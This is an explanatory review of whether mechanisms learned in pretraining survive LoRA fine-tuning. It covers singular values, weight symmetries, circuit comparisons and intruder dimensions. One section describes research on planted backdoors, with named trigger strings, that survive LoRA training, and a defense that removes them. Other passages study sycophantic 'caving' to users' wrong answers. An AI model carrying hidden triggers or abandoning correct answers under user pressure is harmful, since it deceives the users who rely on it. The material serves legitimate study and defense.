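# Low-rank adaptation and whether pretrained mechanisms survive it

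## Low-rank updates, singular values and what it means for a mechanism to survive

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a method for fine-tuning large neural networks. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model a little further, on a smaller body of data, so that it does a particular job better, such as writing database queries or answering as a chat assistant. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) at Microsoft proposed the method in *LoRA*, when the largest language models had grown too big for most users to retrain and store a fresh copy for every job. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Even though the addition is small, it is hard to establish whether what the model learned in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, still works as before, partly because it is hard to define "as before".

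Most of the arithmetic in a language model is multiplying vectors by matrices. The model turns each token (roughly, a word or piece of a word) into a vector of several thousand numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block processes each position separately. Both add their results to a running vector, called the residual stream, which later layers read. Weight matrices hold the numbers that determine these operations. A weight matrix W with m rows and n columns takes an input x of length n and produces an output Wx of length m. Pretraining sets the entries of these matrices, and full fine-tuning can change all of them.

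LoRA restricts the change. Next to a pretrained matrix W₀ it places two thin matrices, B with m rows and r columns and A with r rows and n columns, and the layer then computes with

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

The matrices B and A form the adapter, and the scaled product (α/r)BA is the update. The rank r and the constant α, which scales the update, are both fixed before training; Hu and colleagues tried ranks from 1 to 64. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so the model is initially identical to the pretrained one, and training changes only A and B. After training, one can add the update to W₀ and store a single matrix, so the tuned model runs as fast as the original. Subtracting the update later recovers W₀.

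A rank-r adapter for an m × n matrix trains r(m + n) parameters, while full fine-tuning trains all mn. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix, full fine-tuning can change 16,777,216 entries. A rank-8 adapter has 8 × 4096 numbers in each of A and B, or 65,536 in total, which is one for every 256 entries of the matrix. Hu and colleagues trained adapters with 4.7 million parameters on GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The adapters scored 73.4% on turning questions into database queries, against 73.8% for full fine-tuning, and 91.7% against 89.5% on judging whether one sentence follows from another. When the researchers adapted the query and value matrices of the attention heads, rank 1 did about as well as rank 64. They took this as a sign that adaptation needs few directions, but did not expect it to hold for every task. They thought a task in a language unlike anything in the pretraining text might well need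 the whole model to change.

### Small rank, large effect

A low-rank update BA acts in only a few directions. A reduces the input x to r numbers, and B adds up its r columns, weighted by those numbers, so the change to the output always lies in a space of at most r dimensions. The update has no effect on inputs with Ax = 0. For a rank-8 adapter on a 4096-wide layer, these inputs form a space of at least 4,088 dimensions.

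The intuition that a low-rank update leaves most of a model alone is right in this limited sense. But nearly all real inputs have some component along the remaining eight directions, and a change in one layer alters what every later layer receives. Most importantly, the number of directions does not limit the size of the change along each one.

The standard tool for this is the singular value decomposition, which factors any matrix as W = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are input directions and the columns of U are output directions. These columns are called singular vectors, and those within each matrix are at right angles to one another. Σ has non-negative numbers, the singular values, on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the input is the first column of V, the output is the first column of U multiplied by the first singular value, and likewise for the others. We can therefore read a matrix as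 a set of separate channels, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength. By convention the strongest channel comes first, and a "high-ranking" singular vector is one with a large singular value. The rank of the matrix is the number of nonzero singular values.

In the smallest useful case, W₀ is diag(5, 3), the two-by-two matrix with 5 and 3 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its singular values are 5 and 3, and the layer multiplies input along the first direction by 5 and input along the second by 3. Suppose a rank-one update has the column (1, 0) as B, the row (−5, 0) as A, and α/r = 1. The product BA has −5 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, so W = diag(0, 3). The layer now multiplies input along the first direction by zero, even though W₀ is still stored unchanged. If A is (5, 0) instead, W becomes diag(10, 3), which doubles the layer's original output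 along the first direction.

Both updates have rank one and an update strength of 5, where update strength means the largest singular value of the scaled update. LoRA saves no parameters at this size, since B and A together hold four numbers, as many as W₀. The same arithmetic applies to a 4096 by 4096 matrix, where a rank-one adapter of 8,192 numbers can remove the strongest of the 4,096 channels. The rank r limits how many channels training can add or delete in a matrix. The strength of the update depends on the data, the learning rate, α and how long training runs.

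Measurements on GPT-3 are consistent with this. Hu and colleagues compared one query matrix from the middle of the model with the rank-4 update that training had produced for it. They measured size by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The pretrained matrix had a norm of 61.95 and the update 6.91, about a ninth as much. But within the four input and output directions that the update used, the pretrained matrix had a norm of only 0.32, so the update was about 21.5 times as strong there. At rank 64, the factor fell to about 2.

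For comparison, the pretrained matrix had a norm of 21.67 in its own four strongest directions and 0.02 in four random directions. So the update lay outside the directions that pretraining had made strong, but it was not random. Hu and colleagues concluded that LoRA amplifies features that the model had learned but not emphasized much. That may be right, but the figures come from the weights of one matrix, and the norms do not show what those directions do when the model reads text.

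### Many changed parameters, no effect

Conversely, every weight can change while the outputs stay the same. Suppose a linear layer W₁ = diag(5, 3) feeds a second linear layer W₂, which is the identity matrix. If we rotate the two-dimensional hidden space between them by 45 degrees and have W₂ rotate it back, the rows of W₁ become (3.54, −2.12) and (3.54, 2.12), and those of W₂ become (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). All eight entries have changed, but the product of the two matrices is still diag(5, 3), so every input gives the same output as before.

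*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys transformations that change a network's weights but not the function it computes. For two consecutive linear layers, replacing W₁ with gW₁ and W₂ with W₂g⁻¹ leaves the function unchanged for any invertible matrix g. Real networks have nonlinear functions between many of their layers, which restrict the transformations allowed. With the usual functions that act on each hidden unit separately, the units can still be reordered. Tanh also allows the signs of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights to be flipped together. ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, allows a unit's incoming weights to be multiplied by a positive number if its outgoing weights are divided by the same number.

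Transformers still keep much of the larger freedom to change basis, because in several places no nonlinear function separates two matrices. An attention head computes its attention scores from the product of its query and key matrices, so a change of basis in one cancels against a matching change in the other. The same is true of its value and output matrices. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) lists both among the symmetries that any method for comparing networks by their weights has to handle. Many current transformers also have a symmetry that spans the whole model. They normalise the residual stream with RMSNorm, which rescales a vector by its overall size, and *ARO* (2026) shows that rotating the entire stream leaves the model's function unchanged if every matrix that reads from it or writes to it is rotated to match.

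Nobody expects fine-tuning to perform a pure rotation, and LoRA hardly could. A rotation g would change W₁ by (g − I)W₁, and if W₁ is invertible, a rank-8 update can rotate at most four of the 2,048 independent planes in a 4096-dimensional space. The example applies most to full fine-tuning, and it shows that the distance between two models' weights doesn't measure how much their functions differ.

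A close relative of the rotation does sit inside every adapter. For any invertible r-by-r matrix G,

BA = (BG)(G⁻¹A).

Replacing B and A with BG and G⁻¹A changes the adapter's factors but not its update to the model. For example, multiplying B by 10 and dividing A by 10 makes the columns of B ten times as long but leaves the update the same. When r is above 1, G can also mix the columns of B, so it makes no sense to ask what the third column does. *GPart* (2026) draws the general conclusion that any quantity computed from B and A that shifts under such a change reflects how the adapter was written and is not firm evidence about the adapter itself. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, where they wanted to interpret an adapter's r internal channels one by one. They inserted a ReLU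 between A and B and kept only the few largest activations for each token, so that the channels can only be reordered or rescaled all together without changing what the adapter computes.

For ordinary LoRA, there are two ways to avoid depending on G. One is to compare adapters with a measure that ignores it, as *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* (2024) does by comparing the spaces spanned by the columns of B or the rows of A. The other is to work with the product BA. *W2T* (2026) proves that the singular value decomposition of BA is the same for every equivalent pair of factors, so the update's singular vectors and values can be safely interpreted, unlike the separate factors.

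### What it would mean for a mechanism to survive

Shared parameters are therefore a weak criterion for whether a mechanism survives. The −5 update stops the layer from performing its function, even though every pretrained weight is still stored. The rotation preserves the function despite replacing every weight. Every LoRA model keeps its pretrained weights by construction, which guarantees that the fine-tuning can be undone but nothing about the model while the adapter is switched on.

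A better criterion has to refer to what parts of the model do. Here, a mechanism is a set of components (attention heads, neurons, directions in the residual stream) that together compute something. The interpretability literature often calls such a set a circuit, and researchers identify it by intervening on the components and observing the effects. This definition does not fully settle when two mechanisms are the same. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) cites earlier work showing that one circuit can fit several algorithmic descriptions and that one algorithm can run on many circuits. Mechanisms can therefore be called the same only at a chosen level of description.

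With that proviso, fine-tuning can treat a pretrained mechanism in three ways that matter for the dispute about LoRA. The mechanism is preserved if it still does its old job in the old way. It is recruited if training puts it to a new use. And training has rerouted around it if another path now does its job. (It can also simply be lost, as in the −5 example, and then one expects forgetting, a drop in performance on pretraining text or unrelated tasks.)

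Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, give a good example of a mechanism surviving fine-tuning. They gave Llama-7B sentences about which object is in which box and found 72 attention heads that were enough for the model to answer as well as usual when every other head was replaced by its average output. They then ran the same 72 heads in versions of the model that they or others had fine-tuned on arithmetic. The heads reached 89% of the full model's accuracy in the LoRA version and 88% in the fully fine-tuned one, while random sets of heads got almost nothing right. A new search in the tuned models found about 175 heads, which roughly included the original 72. So the original mechanism still worked, and fine-tuning had added to it.

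Fine-tuning can also recruit an existing mechanism, bringing it into use in a setting where it had been idle. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied caving, in which a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly and then switches to a wrong option when the user adds a remark such as "I think the answer is B." They fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained such a cue. In chat format, the model then caved at least as often as one trained on 939,000 examples. Resetting eight particular heads to the output they give without the cue undid 54% to 73% of the switches, while resetting random heads undid at most 3%. Most base models already follow cues in plain text, so the training recruited an existing mechanism for chat. One could also describe this as preservation with a wider trigger.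 The choice depends on how narrowly one defines the mechanism's original job, which better data will not settle.

The clearest example of rerouting comes from pretraining. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) tracks how Pythia-1b makes verbs agree with their subjects. The model learns agreement early, with one attention head in layer 15 carrying most of the information about singular and plural. Later in training, a head in layer 13 takes over this role, and the model still makes verbs agree.

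A variant of rerouting leaves the old parts in place but unused. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 medium on pairs of preferred and rejected texts to make its language less toxic. Its toxicity score fell by more than half. The weight vectors that promote toxic words had barely changed, but the model's activations now tended to miss the regions that trigger them. Reactivating those vectors made the model toxic again. However, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) examined four models and found that a handful of toxic neurons did not fully explain the reduction in toxicity.

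### Weights, activations, behaviour and intervention

Researchers who want to tell these outcomes apart have four kinds of evidence to draw on.

Weights are the easiest evidence to get, and with LoRA the update is a complete record of what training did to each matrix. Its singular values and vectors show which layers changed, in how many directions, how strongly, and whether those directions match any that the pretrained matrix already had. They don't show what a direction is for, or whether any real text ever produces a signal along it. In the toxicity study, every parameter group kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original values (1 would mean the same direction), while the behaviour changed a great deal. This mismatch between weights and behaviour also occurs with deliberate edits. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited the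 weights of five models to shorten their answers. In two of the five, ordinary full fine-tuning brought back most or all of the length while leaving the edit almost untouched.

Activations, the vectors a model computes as it processes a text, show which directions are in use and on which inputs. They can distinguish models that behave alike. Sun and Toneva wrote six procedures for checking whether ten numbers form a permutation of 1 to 10, four based on sorting and two on counting, and produced 100 networks for each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. A score based on the similarity of their internal representations averaged 0.43 between networks that used different sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting networks and counting networks.

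But an activation may accompany a computation without contributing to it. Some heads in the caving study attend strongly to the letter of the option the user suggested. This attention could cause the model to pick that option, or it could occur because the model is about to pick it. Gupta and colleagues so treat this attention as descriptive evidence and base their causal claims on interventions.

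Behaviour is what users care about in the end, and only behaviour can establish that a model still does a job, but it is poor evidence of how the model does it. The 600 permutation checkers are a small, artificial example. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) gives a more realistic one. It compares two versions of a 3-billion-parameter model trained on science questions, one by imitating correct answers and the other with reinforcement learning on top. The reinforcement-learning version's outputs drifted further from the original model's, yet it kept about 68% of the attention heads in the original circuit, against 52% for the imitation version. It also forgot less. This is a single small model, so the percentages may not carry over, but a model can evidently keep more of the original mechanism even when its outputs drift further.

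Behavioural comparisons also depend on the prompt format. In chat format, four of six base models in the caving study could barely answer the questions, which left them few correct answers to abandon. In four of the six pairs, later training therefore seemed to increase caving. When both models in a pair received the questions as plain text, the increase vanished or reversed in three of those four.

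Only causal intervention gives direct evidence of what a component contributes. The experimenter changes something inside the model, holds the rest fixed, and measures the effect. Ablation switches components off. Activation patching replaces a component's output with its output on another prompt or in another model. Masiak and colleagues looked for the parts of an adapter that implement a hidden trigger, and they state two tests that a candidate set of parts must pass. Switching the set off must remove the behaviour completely on held-out prompts (necessity), and switching off everything else in the adapter must leave the behaviour nearly intact (sufficiency).

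Comparing the same intervention before and after fine-tuning gives each outcome a different signature:

| Outcome | Switch the old components off in the base model | Switch them off in the tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Preserved | The old job fails | The old job fails |
| Recruited | The old job fails | The new behaviour fails too |
| Rerouted around | The old job fails | The old job carries on |

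In practice, results rarely fit neatly into one cell. Models often have backup components that take over when others fail, so the base model may also keep doing the job. An intervention also tests only the parts the experimenter thought to include. Gupta and colleagues copied the base model's query and output weights for the relevant heads into a fully trained chat model and found that caving hardly changed, which indicates that the difference between the two models does not lie in those weights. However, the copied heads still received their inputs from the chat model's other layers, so the test could not rule out changes upstream.

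Part of the answer lies upstream, at least for the last stage of training. In two model families, the same researchers swapped the attention patterns in six middle layers between the models from before and after the final reinforcement-learning stage. This moved the effect of a suggested answer 61% to 73% of the way from one model's level to the other's. Their first controls nearly hid this result in one family, where swapping some random sets of six layers worked equally well. Those sets happened to include a layer holding one of the mechanism's main heads, and new random sets without that layer all stayed below 30%.

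A list of components is also not a reliable way to identify a mechanism across training. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports that after standard LoRA training on short-answer tasks, the same search procedure found a circuit roughly half the size of the one it had found before. The smaller circuit could mean that training replaced the mechanism with another, or that it concentrated the mechanism in fewer components. Distinguishing these would require testing what the dropped components still do.

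There are three competing interpretations of this evidence. The first is that pretrained mechanisms keep working and the adapter adds a modest correction. The second is that LoRA writes strong new directions into the weight matrices, and these interfere with what the model could already do. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) calls these directions intruder dimensions. The third is that training mostly draws on representations the model already had, which would help explain emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow from fine-tuning on narrow harmful data.

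## The case that LoRA leaves pretrained mechanisms in place

The argument for preservation is that if a pretrained model already has most of the ability a task requires, a small adjustment should be enough to bring it out and would leave the rest of the model working as before. There is good evidence that small adjustments are often enough, but the evidence that they preserve the rest of the model is weaker, and some of it applies equally to full fine-tuning.

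### Tuning a model with a few hundred numbers

The argument is slightly older than LoRA. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) asked how ordinary training can tune hundreds of millions of parameters on only a few thousand labelled examples. They answered that most tasks have a low intrinsic dimension, meaning a model can reach a good solution by adjusting very few numbers.

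To measure this, they put all D weights of a model into one long vector θ₀ and replaced it with

θ = θ₀ + P(z),

where z is a list of d trainable numbers and P is a fixed random map from d dimensions to D. Training changes only z, and z = 0 gives back the pretrained model. The experimenter repeats the training with different values of d and looks for the smallest one that reaches 90% of the full fine-tuning score. If full fine-tuning gets 85% of the answers right, for example, the threshold is 76.5%.

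RoBERTa-Large, a language model with 355 million parameters, needed only 207 trainable numbers to learn to judge whether two sentences paraphrase each other, and 774 for a similar task with pairs of questions. Aghajanyan and colleagues also pretrained a smaller RoBERTa from scratch and measured this count, called the intrinsic dimension, for six tasks every 10,000 steps. It kept falling, although pretraining never included those tasks. Larger published models also tended to need fewer numbers.

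The preservation view is most persuasive here. The 207 numbers take up less than a kilobyte, which seems too little to hold a method for recognising paraphrases. The method must mostly be in the pretrained weights already, and the 207 numbers only have to select it.

However, a change described by only 207 numbers can still alter every weight, because the random map P spreads each number over the whole network. The change to any one matrix will generally have full rank. The threshold is also lenient, because both tasks have yes-or-no answers and a model that always gives the more common answer gets at least half of them right.

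Hu and colleagues cited this work as their inspiration for LoRA and hypothesised, by analogy, that weight changes during fine-tuning have a low "intrinsic rank", meaning they lie along few directions. A low intrinsic dimension does not imply a low rank. A rank-one update to a 1024 × 1024 matrix has 2,048 trainable numbers, about ten times the 207 that RoBERTa-Large needed in total, and the weight change those 207 numbers produce is not low-rank.

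The hypothesis therefore needed its own evidence. Besides reporting scores at rank 1, Hu and colleagues compared adapters trained on GPT-3 at rank 8 and rank 64. The two adapters' strongest input directions overlapped substantially (above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), but their remaining directions did not. They concluded that the top direction provides most of the benefit and that the others may contain mostly noise from training. This would explain why one direction was enough on their tasks, but the comparison does not show how that direction affects the pretrained model's existing computation.

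### One direction in every matrix

Reasoning, where a model writes out a long chain of working before it answers, is a harder test than paraphrase detection. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained a rank-1 adapter on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a chat model with 32 billion parameters. They trained it for five passes over 1,000 worked solutions from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. They adapted all seven weight matrices in each of the 64 layers, three in the feed-forward block (the MLP) and four in attention, and compared the result with a fully fine-tuned version.

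| Benchmark | Original model | Rank-1 adapter | Full fine-tuning | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 (mathematics problems) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science questions) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The three AIME scores correspond to 7, 15 and 18 problems solved out of 30, so the 73% is a rough figure. Still, the adapter got most of the improvement by training less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model has. A thousand examples are unlikely to have added much mathematical knowledge. More plausibly, the model already had most of that knowledge, and training made it work through problems at greater length.

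The rank-1 change was larger than it sounds. The adapter has one direction in each of 448 matrices and nearly ten million parameters in total, or 0.03% of 32 billion. One direction can be enough to silence a channel, as in the diag(5, 3) example.

Ward and colleagues then switched off one adapter component at a time to see which ones mattered, measuring how far the model's output probabilities moved. Components in the middle and late layers had the largest effects, especially in layers 44 to 46 and 62, and MLP adapters mattered more than attention adapters. When the researchers switched off all the attention adapters, benchmark scores fell but stayed above the original model's. Without the MLP adapters, the model did badly on all three benchmarks and fell below the original on one.

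The MLP result is hard to reconcile with the preservation view. Turning off the MLP adapters returns every feed-forward matrix to its pretrained value and leaves only the attention adapters active. If these were a modest addition to an intact model, the model should have scored about as well as the original or better. On one benchmark, however, the attention changes evidently did harm without the MLP changes. The complete adapter may still do no damage, since training fitted the two halves to each other, but its parts are not harmless when added to a working model separately.

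A rank-1 adapter is also unusually easy to inspect because, in each matrix, A reduces the input to a single number, which measures how far the input points along one direction. Ward and colleagues recorded these numbers for all 448 components over the training texts. For each component, they gave a language model the 64 passages with the strongest activations and asked it to describe what they had in common. One component was active on the word "Wait", which reasoning models often write when they begin to recheck their work. Another was active on single-letter variables and exponents, and a third on the numbers that mark positions in a molecule.

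The language model classified about 22% of the components as having one clear meaning, roughly the same share as for ordinary neurons in the original MLPs. The researchers also trained a sparse autoencoder on the 448 numbers. This network re-describes activations as a larger set of features, few of which are active at once, and 62% of its features had one clear meaning.

These descriptions give the preservation view some support, because a single direction can only pick out "Wait" or a molecule number if the activations already distinguish them. But they only show when a component is active, not what it contributes. Ward and colleagues tried to find out what components contribute by steering, which means adding a component's direction to the activations by hand, but the results were inconclusive. Noticeable effects required more than 50 times the normal strength, and the model then mostly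 kept backtracking.

The experiment shows that a small addition was enough to get most of the gain. It did not test whether the original model's mechanisms still work as before in the tuned model. The addition could run alongside the original computation, feed it different inputs or override it, and the benchmark scores might be the same in each case.

### Backdoors that survive fine-tuning

Backdoors provide better evidence on whether LoRA leaves the rest of a model alone. A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Experimenters can use one to test whether old behaviour survives later training, because they know exactly what the behaviour is and how to trigger it, and the later training data don't include it.

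Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, studied text classifiers based on BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA. They first used full fine-tuning on 1,500 poisoned examples to plant a backdoor, triggered by either the rare string "mn" or the sentence "I watched this 3D movie". The poisoned models gave inputs with the trigger the attacker's label more than 95% of the time. They then fine-tuned these models on clean data from a related task and measured how often the trigger still worked.

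Across 18 combinations of model, trigger and dataset, the trigger worked in 84% to 100% of cases after LoRA training and in 9% to 100% after full fine-tuning. Luong and Chen took both sets of results from an earlier study. For RoBERTa on film reviews with the "mn" trigger, accuracy on ordinary inputs was about 95% after both methods, but the trigger still worked on 99.7% of inputs after LoRA and on only 14% after full fine-tuning.

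Luong and Chen argue that low-rank updates fail to overwrite the backdoor because they are too weak, whereas the usual explanation has been that they lack the capacity. In their BERT and RoBERTa models, the largest singular value of the update was far below that of the pretrained matrix in every layer. They then proved how much strength would be enough in a simplified case, where a single linear layer W₀ + sBA assigns the labels and s is the scaling factor α/r.

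The argument follows the margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the score of the attacker's label. On an input with the trigger, the pretrained weights make the margin negative. How negative depends on the largest singular value of W₀, written σ_pre, and on the fraction ρ_bd of that strength that acts in the attacker's favour. The update pushes the other way. Its push is at least s × ρ_eff × σ_Δ, where σ_Δ is the largest singular value of BA before scaling. The fraction ρ_eff measures how strongly the update favours the correct label on clean text, minus the most that the trigger can disturb this. If ρ_eff is positive, the correct label wins whenever

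s > (ρ_bd / ρ_eff) × (σ_pre / σ_Δ).

If σ_pre is 40 times σ_Δ and the two fractions are equal, any s above 40 guarantees that the correct label wins. In the LoRA experiments, s was only 1 or 2.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a much weaker update could also remove the backdoor if it cancelled the trigger's direction exactly. The proof also has a slip, since it requires an upper bound on the backdoor's strength but the stated assumption gives a lower bound. The argument works if ρ_bd is the exact strength.

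The prediction held up in one test, in which Luong and Chen multiplied a finished LoRA update for LLaMA by larger and larger factors. At first the trigger kept working almost every time, and then its success rate dropped sharply. At a factor of 128, accuracy on ordinary inputs also fell. This fits the idea that the backdoor was still intact under the adapter, which was too weak to override it. If so, even a strong enough adapter would only override the backdoor, not remove it.

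Luong and Chen's other explanation concerns the direction of the update. They compared the update's leading singular vector with the 32 strongest singular vectors of the pretrained matrix and found a low but nonzero similarity. They suspect that this overlap includes directions that respond to the trigger. The evidence is weak, because a random vector in 1,024 dimensions, the width of BERT-large, has a cosine similarity of about 0.07 with the closest of 32 others.

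Low rank alone does not seem to protect the backdoor, because a low-rank update can suppress old behaviour quite well when the training procedure is designed for that. Luong and Chen's method, RoRA, still trains a low-rank adapter, but it randomly drops a tenth of the pretrained weights during training, which forces the adapter to learn more of the task. It also penalises overlap with pretrained directions and strengthens the update afterwards. For BERT on film reviews with the "mn" trigger, RoRA cut the trigger's success rate from 99.7% to 7.5%. With RoBERTa, dropping weights alone cut it to about 10%.

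Backdoors reliably survive LoRA, often much better than they survive full fine-tuning. But full fine-tuning also left the trigger working more than 90% of the time in eight of the 18 combinations, including all six on a task about grammatical sentences. Part of the reason must be that none of the clean examples contained the trigger, so nothing in training directly penalised the response to it.

Similarity between the old and new tasks also doesn't explain every case in which the adapters stayed weak. Some of the poisoned models did get more than 80% of the new task right before any further training. But the LLaMA model that learned its backdoor on film reviews scored only 51% on the new set of reviews, about the level of guessing, and its backdoor still survived LoRA training completely.

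The experiments also measured only behaviour. The trigger still produced the attacker's label, presumably through the same mechanism as before, but Luong and Chen did not trace the components involved. And the attacker had planted the behaviour in a short round of fine-tuning. An ability built up over the whole of pretraining might be more robust, or it might share more components with the new task and be easier to disturb.

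### Circuits before and after fine-tuning

Circuit comparisons examine the mechanism itself. The most direct evidence for preservation is still the study by Prakash and colleagues, in which the 72 attention heads that track objects in boxes kept working after arithmetic training. They tested both whether the same heads matter and what those heads do.

The model reads a text such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", followed by "Box F contains the", and has to continue with "apple". One group of heads gathers information within each statement. Others find the position of the statement about Box F and pass that position to the end of the text, where the last group uses it to fetch the object. The researchers checked these roles by patching in a group's output from a different prompt. If the heads carry a position, patching in output from a prompt about the third box in its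 list should make the model name the third object in its own text, and it mostly did. The groups had the same roles in the LoRA version and in the fully fine-tuned one.

Arithmetic training also raised the model's accuracy on this task from 66% to 82%. Prakash and colleagues copied the output of the object-fetching heads from each tuned model into the original model, which then did as well as the tuned ones. This could only work if the original model could use what those heads produce. So fine-tuning had improved a step of the old mechanism rather than building a separate one.

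This is about the strongest evidence available for preservation, but it covers only one task, and the model never trained on that task. The researchers also left all the MLPs running while they tested the heads, so they would have missed any changes in the MLPs. Most importantly, the old heads did about equally well after LoRA and after full fine-tuning, so the low rank of the update was not what kept the mechanism in place.

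The results differ when the model can't yet do the task. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, used LoRA to train Pythia-1.4B on five kinds of arithmetic problem, of which it initially got only 16% to 40% right. They described each circuit by its components and its edges, which are the connections that carry one component's output to another. They estimated how much the answer would change if each edge carried the signal from an altered problem, and kept the 5% of edges with the largest effect. During training, most components stayed in the circuit, but the edges changed two to three times as fast as the components. Wang and colleagues contrast this with the results of Prakash and colleagues, who had found mainly additions.

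The two findings are compatible. Llama-7B already had a working mechanism for the box task, while Pythia could barely continue a number sequence, so it had little mechanism to preserve. Pretrained mechanisms may survive mainly for tasks the model could already do.

The same experiments also weaken the argument that a small-rank adapter must leave the model's computation unchanged. On the five tasks, a rank-2 adapter recovered between 68% and 93% of the gain from full fine-tuning, almost the same range as in the reasoning study. The circuits come from LoRA runs on the same model, though not necessarily at rank 2. Even so, a tiny adapter can evidently recover most of the gain on a task that the model mostly failed before, and the connections between the model's components can change a good deal during the fine-tuning.

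*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) provides a baseline for these turnover figures. It examines anchoring, the tendency of a model's estimate to shift toward a number in the prompt. In two model families, the base model and its instruction-tuned version shared 64% to 66% of their top edges. Within a single model, the circuits for low and high anchors shared 66% to 71%. Instruction tuning therefore changed the list of edges only slightly more than changing the anchor did, which suggests that a model can lose a third of its top edges and keep much the same mechanism.

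The overlap that Rojas Nunez and colleagues found is less impressive when compared with chance. The original circuit contained 297 of the model's 576 heads, and 52% of those remained in the circuit after imitation training. The new circuit contained about 265 heads, and a random choice of that many would include 46% of the original circuit on average. After reinforcement learning, 68% remained, which is further above the roughly 51% expected by chance. To say that imitation training replaced the circuit, one would also need to know how well two searches on the same model agree.

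The newest comparisons examine models that give in to a user's wrong suggestion. They mostly compare base models with released chat models, so they concern post-training in general rather than LoRA. Gupta and colleagues replaced one attention layer's output at a time with its output on a prompt without the suggestion. Replacing the most effective layer's output removed 51% of the caving in base models and 54% in chat models, and that layer was the same in three of the five base-chat pairs. They call this comparison weak because it covers only five pairs and the uncertainty for each is wide.

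*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that post-training left the heads that retrieve the answer almost unchanged. The heads that carry the user's opinion also existed in the base model, but the average effect of the ten strongest more than doubled after post-training, from 0.051 to 0.116. Both groups would count as preserved in a list of heads, but the balance between them shifted towards the user's opinion, which can be enough to change the model's answer.

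## The case that LoRA adds new directions that interfere

Shuttleworth and colleagues (2024, presented at NeurIPS 2025) compared entire weight matrices, rather than selected circuits, before and after fine-tuning. They found that LoRA had added what they called intruder dimensions to many matrices. These are singular vectors that have large singular values and are unlike any in the pretrained matrix. Full fine-tuning to about the same task accuracy produced almost none. Scaling down the intruder dimensions in a fine-tuned model restored some of what it had forgotten, often with little loss of performance on the new task.

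Shuttleworth and colleagues confirm that LoRA generally causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning, but they argue that most of the forgetting it does cause comes from the intruder dimensions.

### Finding an intruder

The search procedure treats each weight matrix separately:

1. Compute the singular value decompositions of the pretrained matrix W₀ and the fine-tuned matrix W.
2. Take the k strongest output directions of W.
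3. For each of them, compute the cosine similarity with every output direction of W₀, and keep the highest value.
4. If that value is below a threshold ε, count the direction as an intruder.

The model's total is the sum of the counts for all its matrices. Researchers can choose both k and ε. Shuttleworth and colleagues varied ε while examining the top 10 directions (k = 10), and varied k while holding ε at 0.5.

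*Beyond LoRA* (2026) compares singular vectors using the absolute value of their cosine similarity, because a singular vector has no fixed sign. Flipping the signs of an output direction and its matching input direction leaves the matrix unchanged. Without the absolute value, an old direction with its sign flipped would have a similarity of −1 and would wrongly count as new.

A direction can count as new even though it is a combination of old ones, because the procedure compares it with the old directions one at a time. The 4,096 output directions of a 4096 × 4096 matrix are at right angles to one another, so every possible vector is some combination of them. With the old directions as axes, the vector whose 4,096 entries all equal 1/64 has length 1, and its cosine similarity with every old direction is 1/64, or about 0.016. This is the lowest possible value for the best match, which is 1/√n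 in n dimensions. The best match for a random direction in 4,096 dimensions is only slightly higher, at about 0.06.

A threshold of 0.5 is much more lenient than this. An equal mix of five old directions has a similarity of 0.45 with each of them, so it counts as an intruder. "New" therefore means that no single channel in the pretrained matrix had this output direction, though the model may well have already used all the directions that make up the mix.

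The choice of k matters because weaker singular vectors are unstable. Many of their singular values are close together, so a small change to the matrix can rotate the vectors a lot. Suppose two channels have strengths of 1.01 and 1.00, and an update feeds each into the other with a strength of 0.05. Both singular vectors then rotate by about 42 degrees.

*Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) examines all directions and counts one as new unless it closely matches a direction in the pretrained matrix. By this measure, roughly 96% or more of the directions are new after both standard LoRA and ordinary dense training of one type of feed-forward matrix. The methods differ mainly in how much of the matrix's total strength these directions carry, so a count of new directions is informative only if it focuses on the strong ones,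 as the top-10 rule does.

### Where intruders appear

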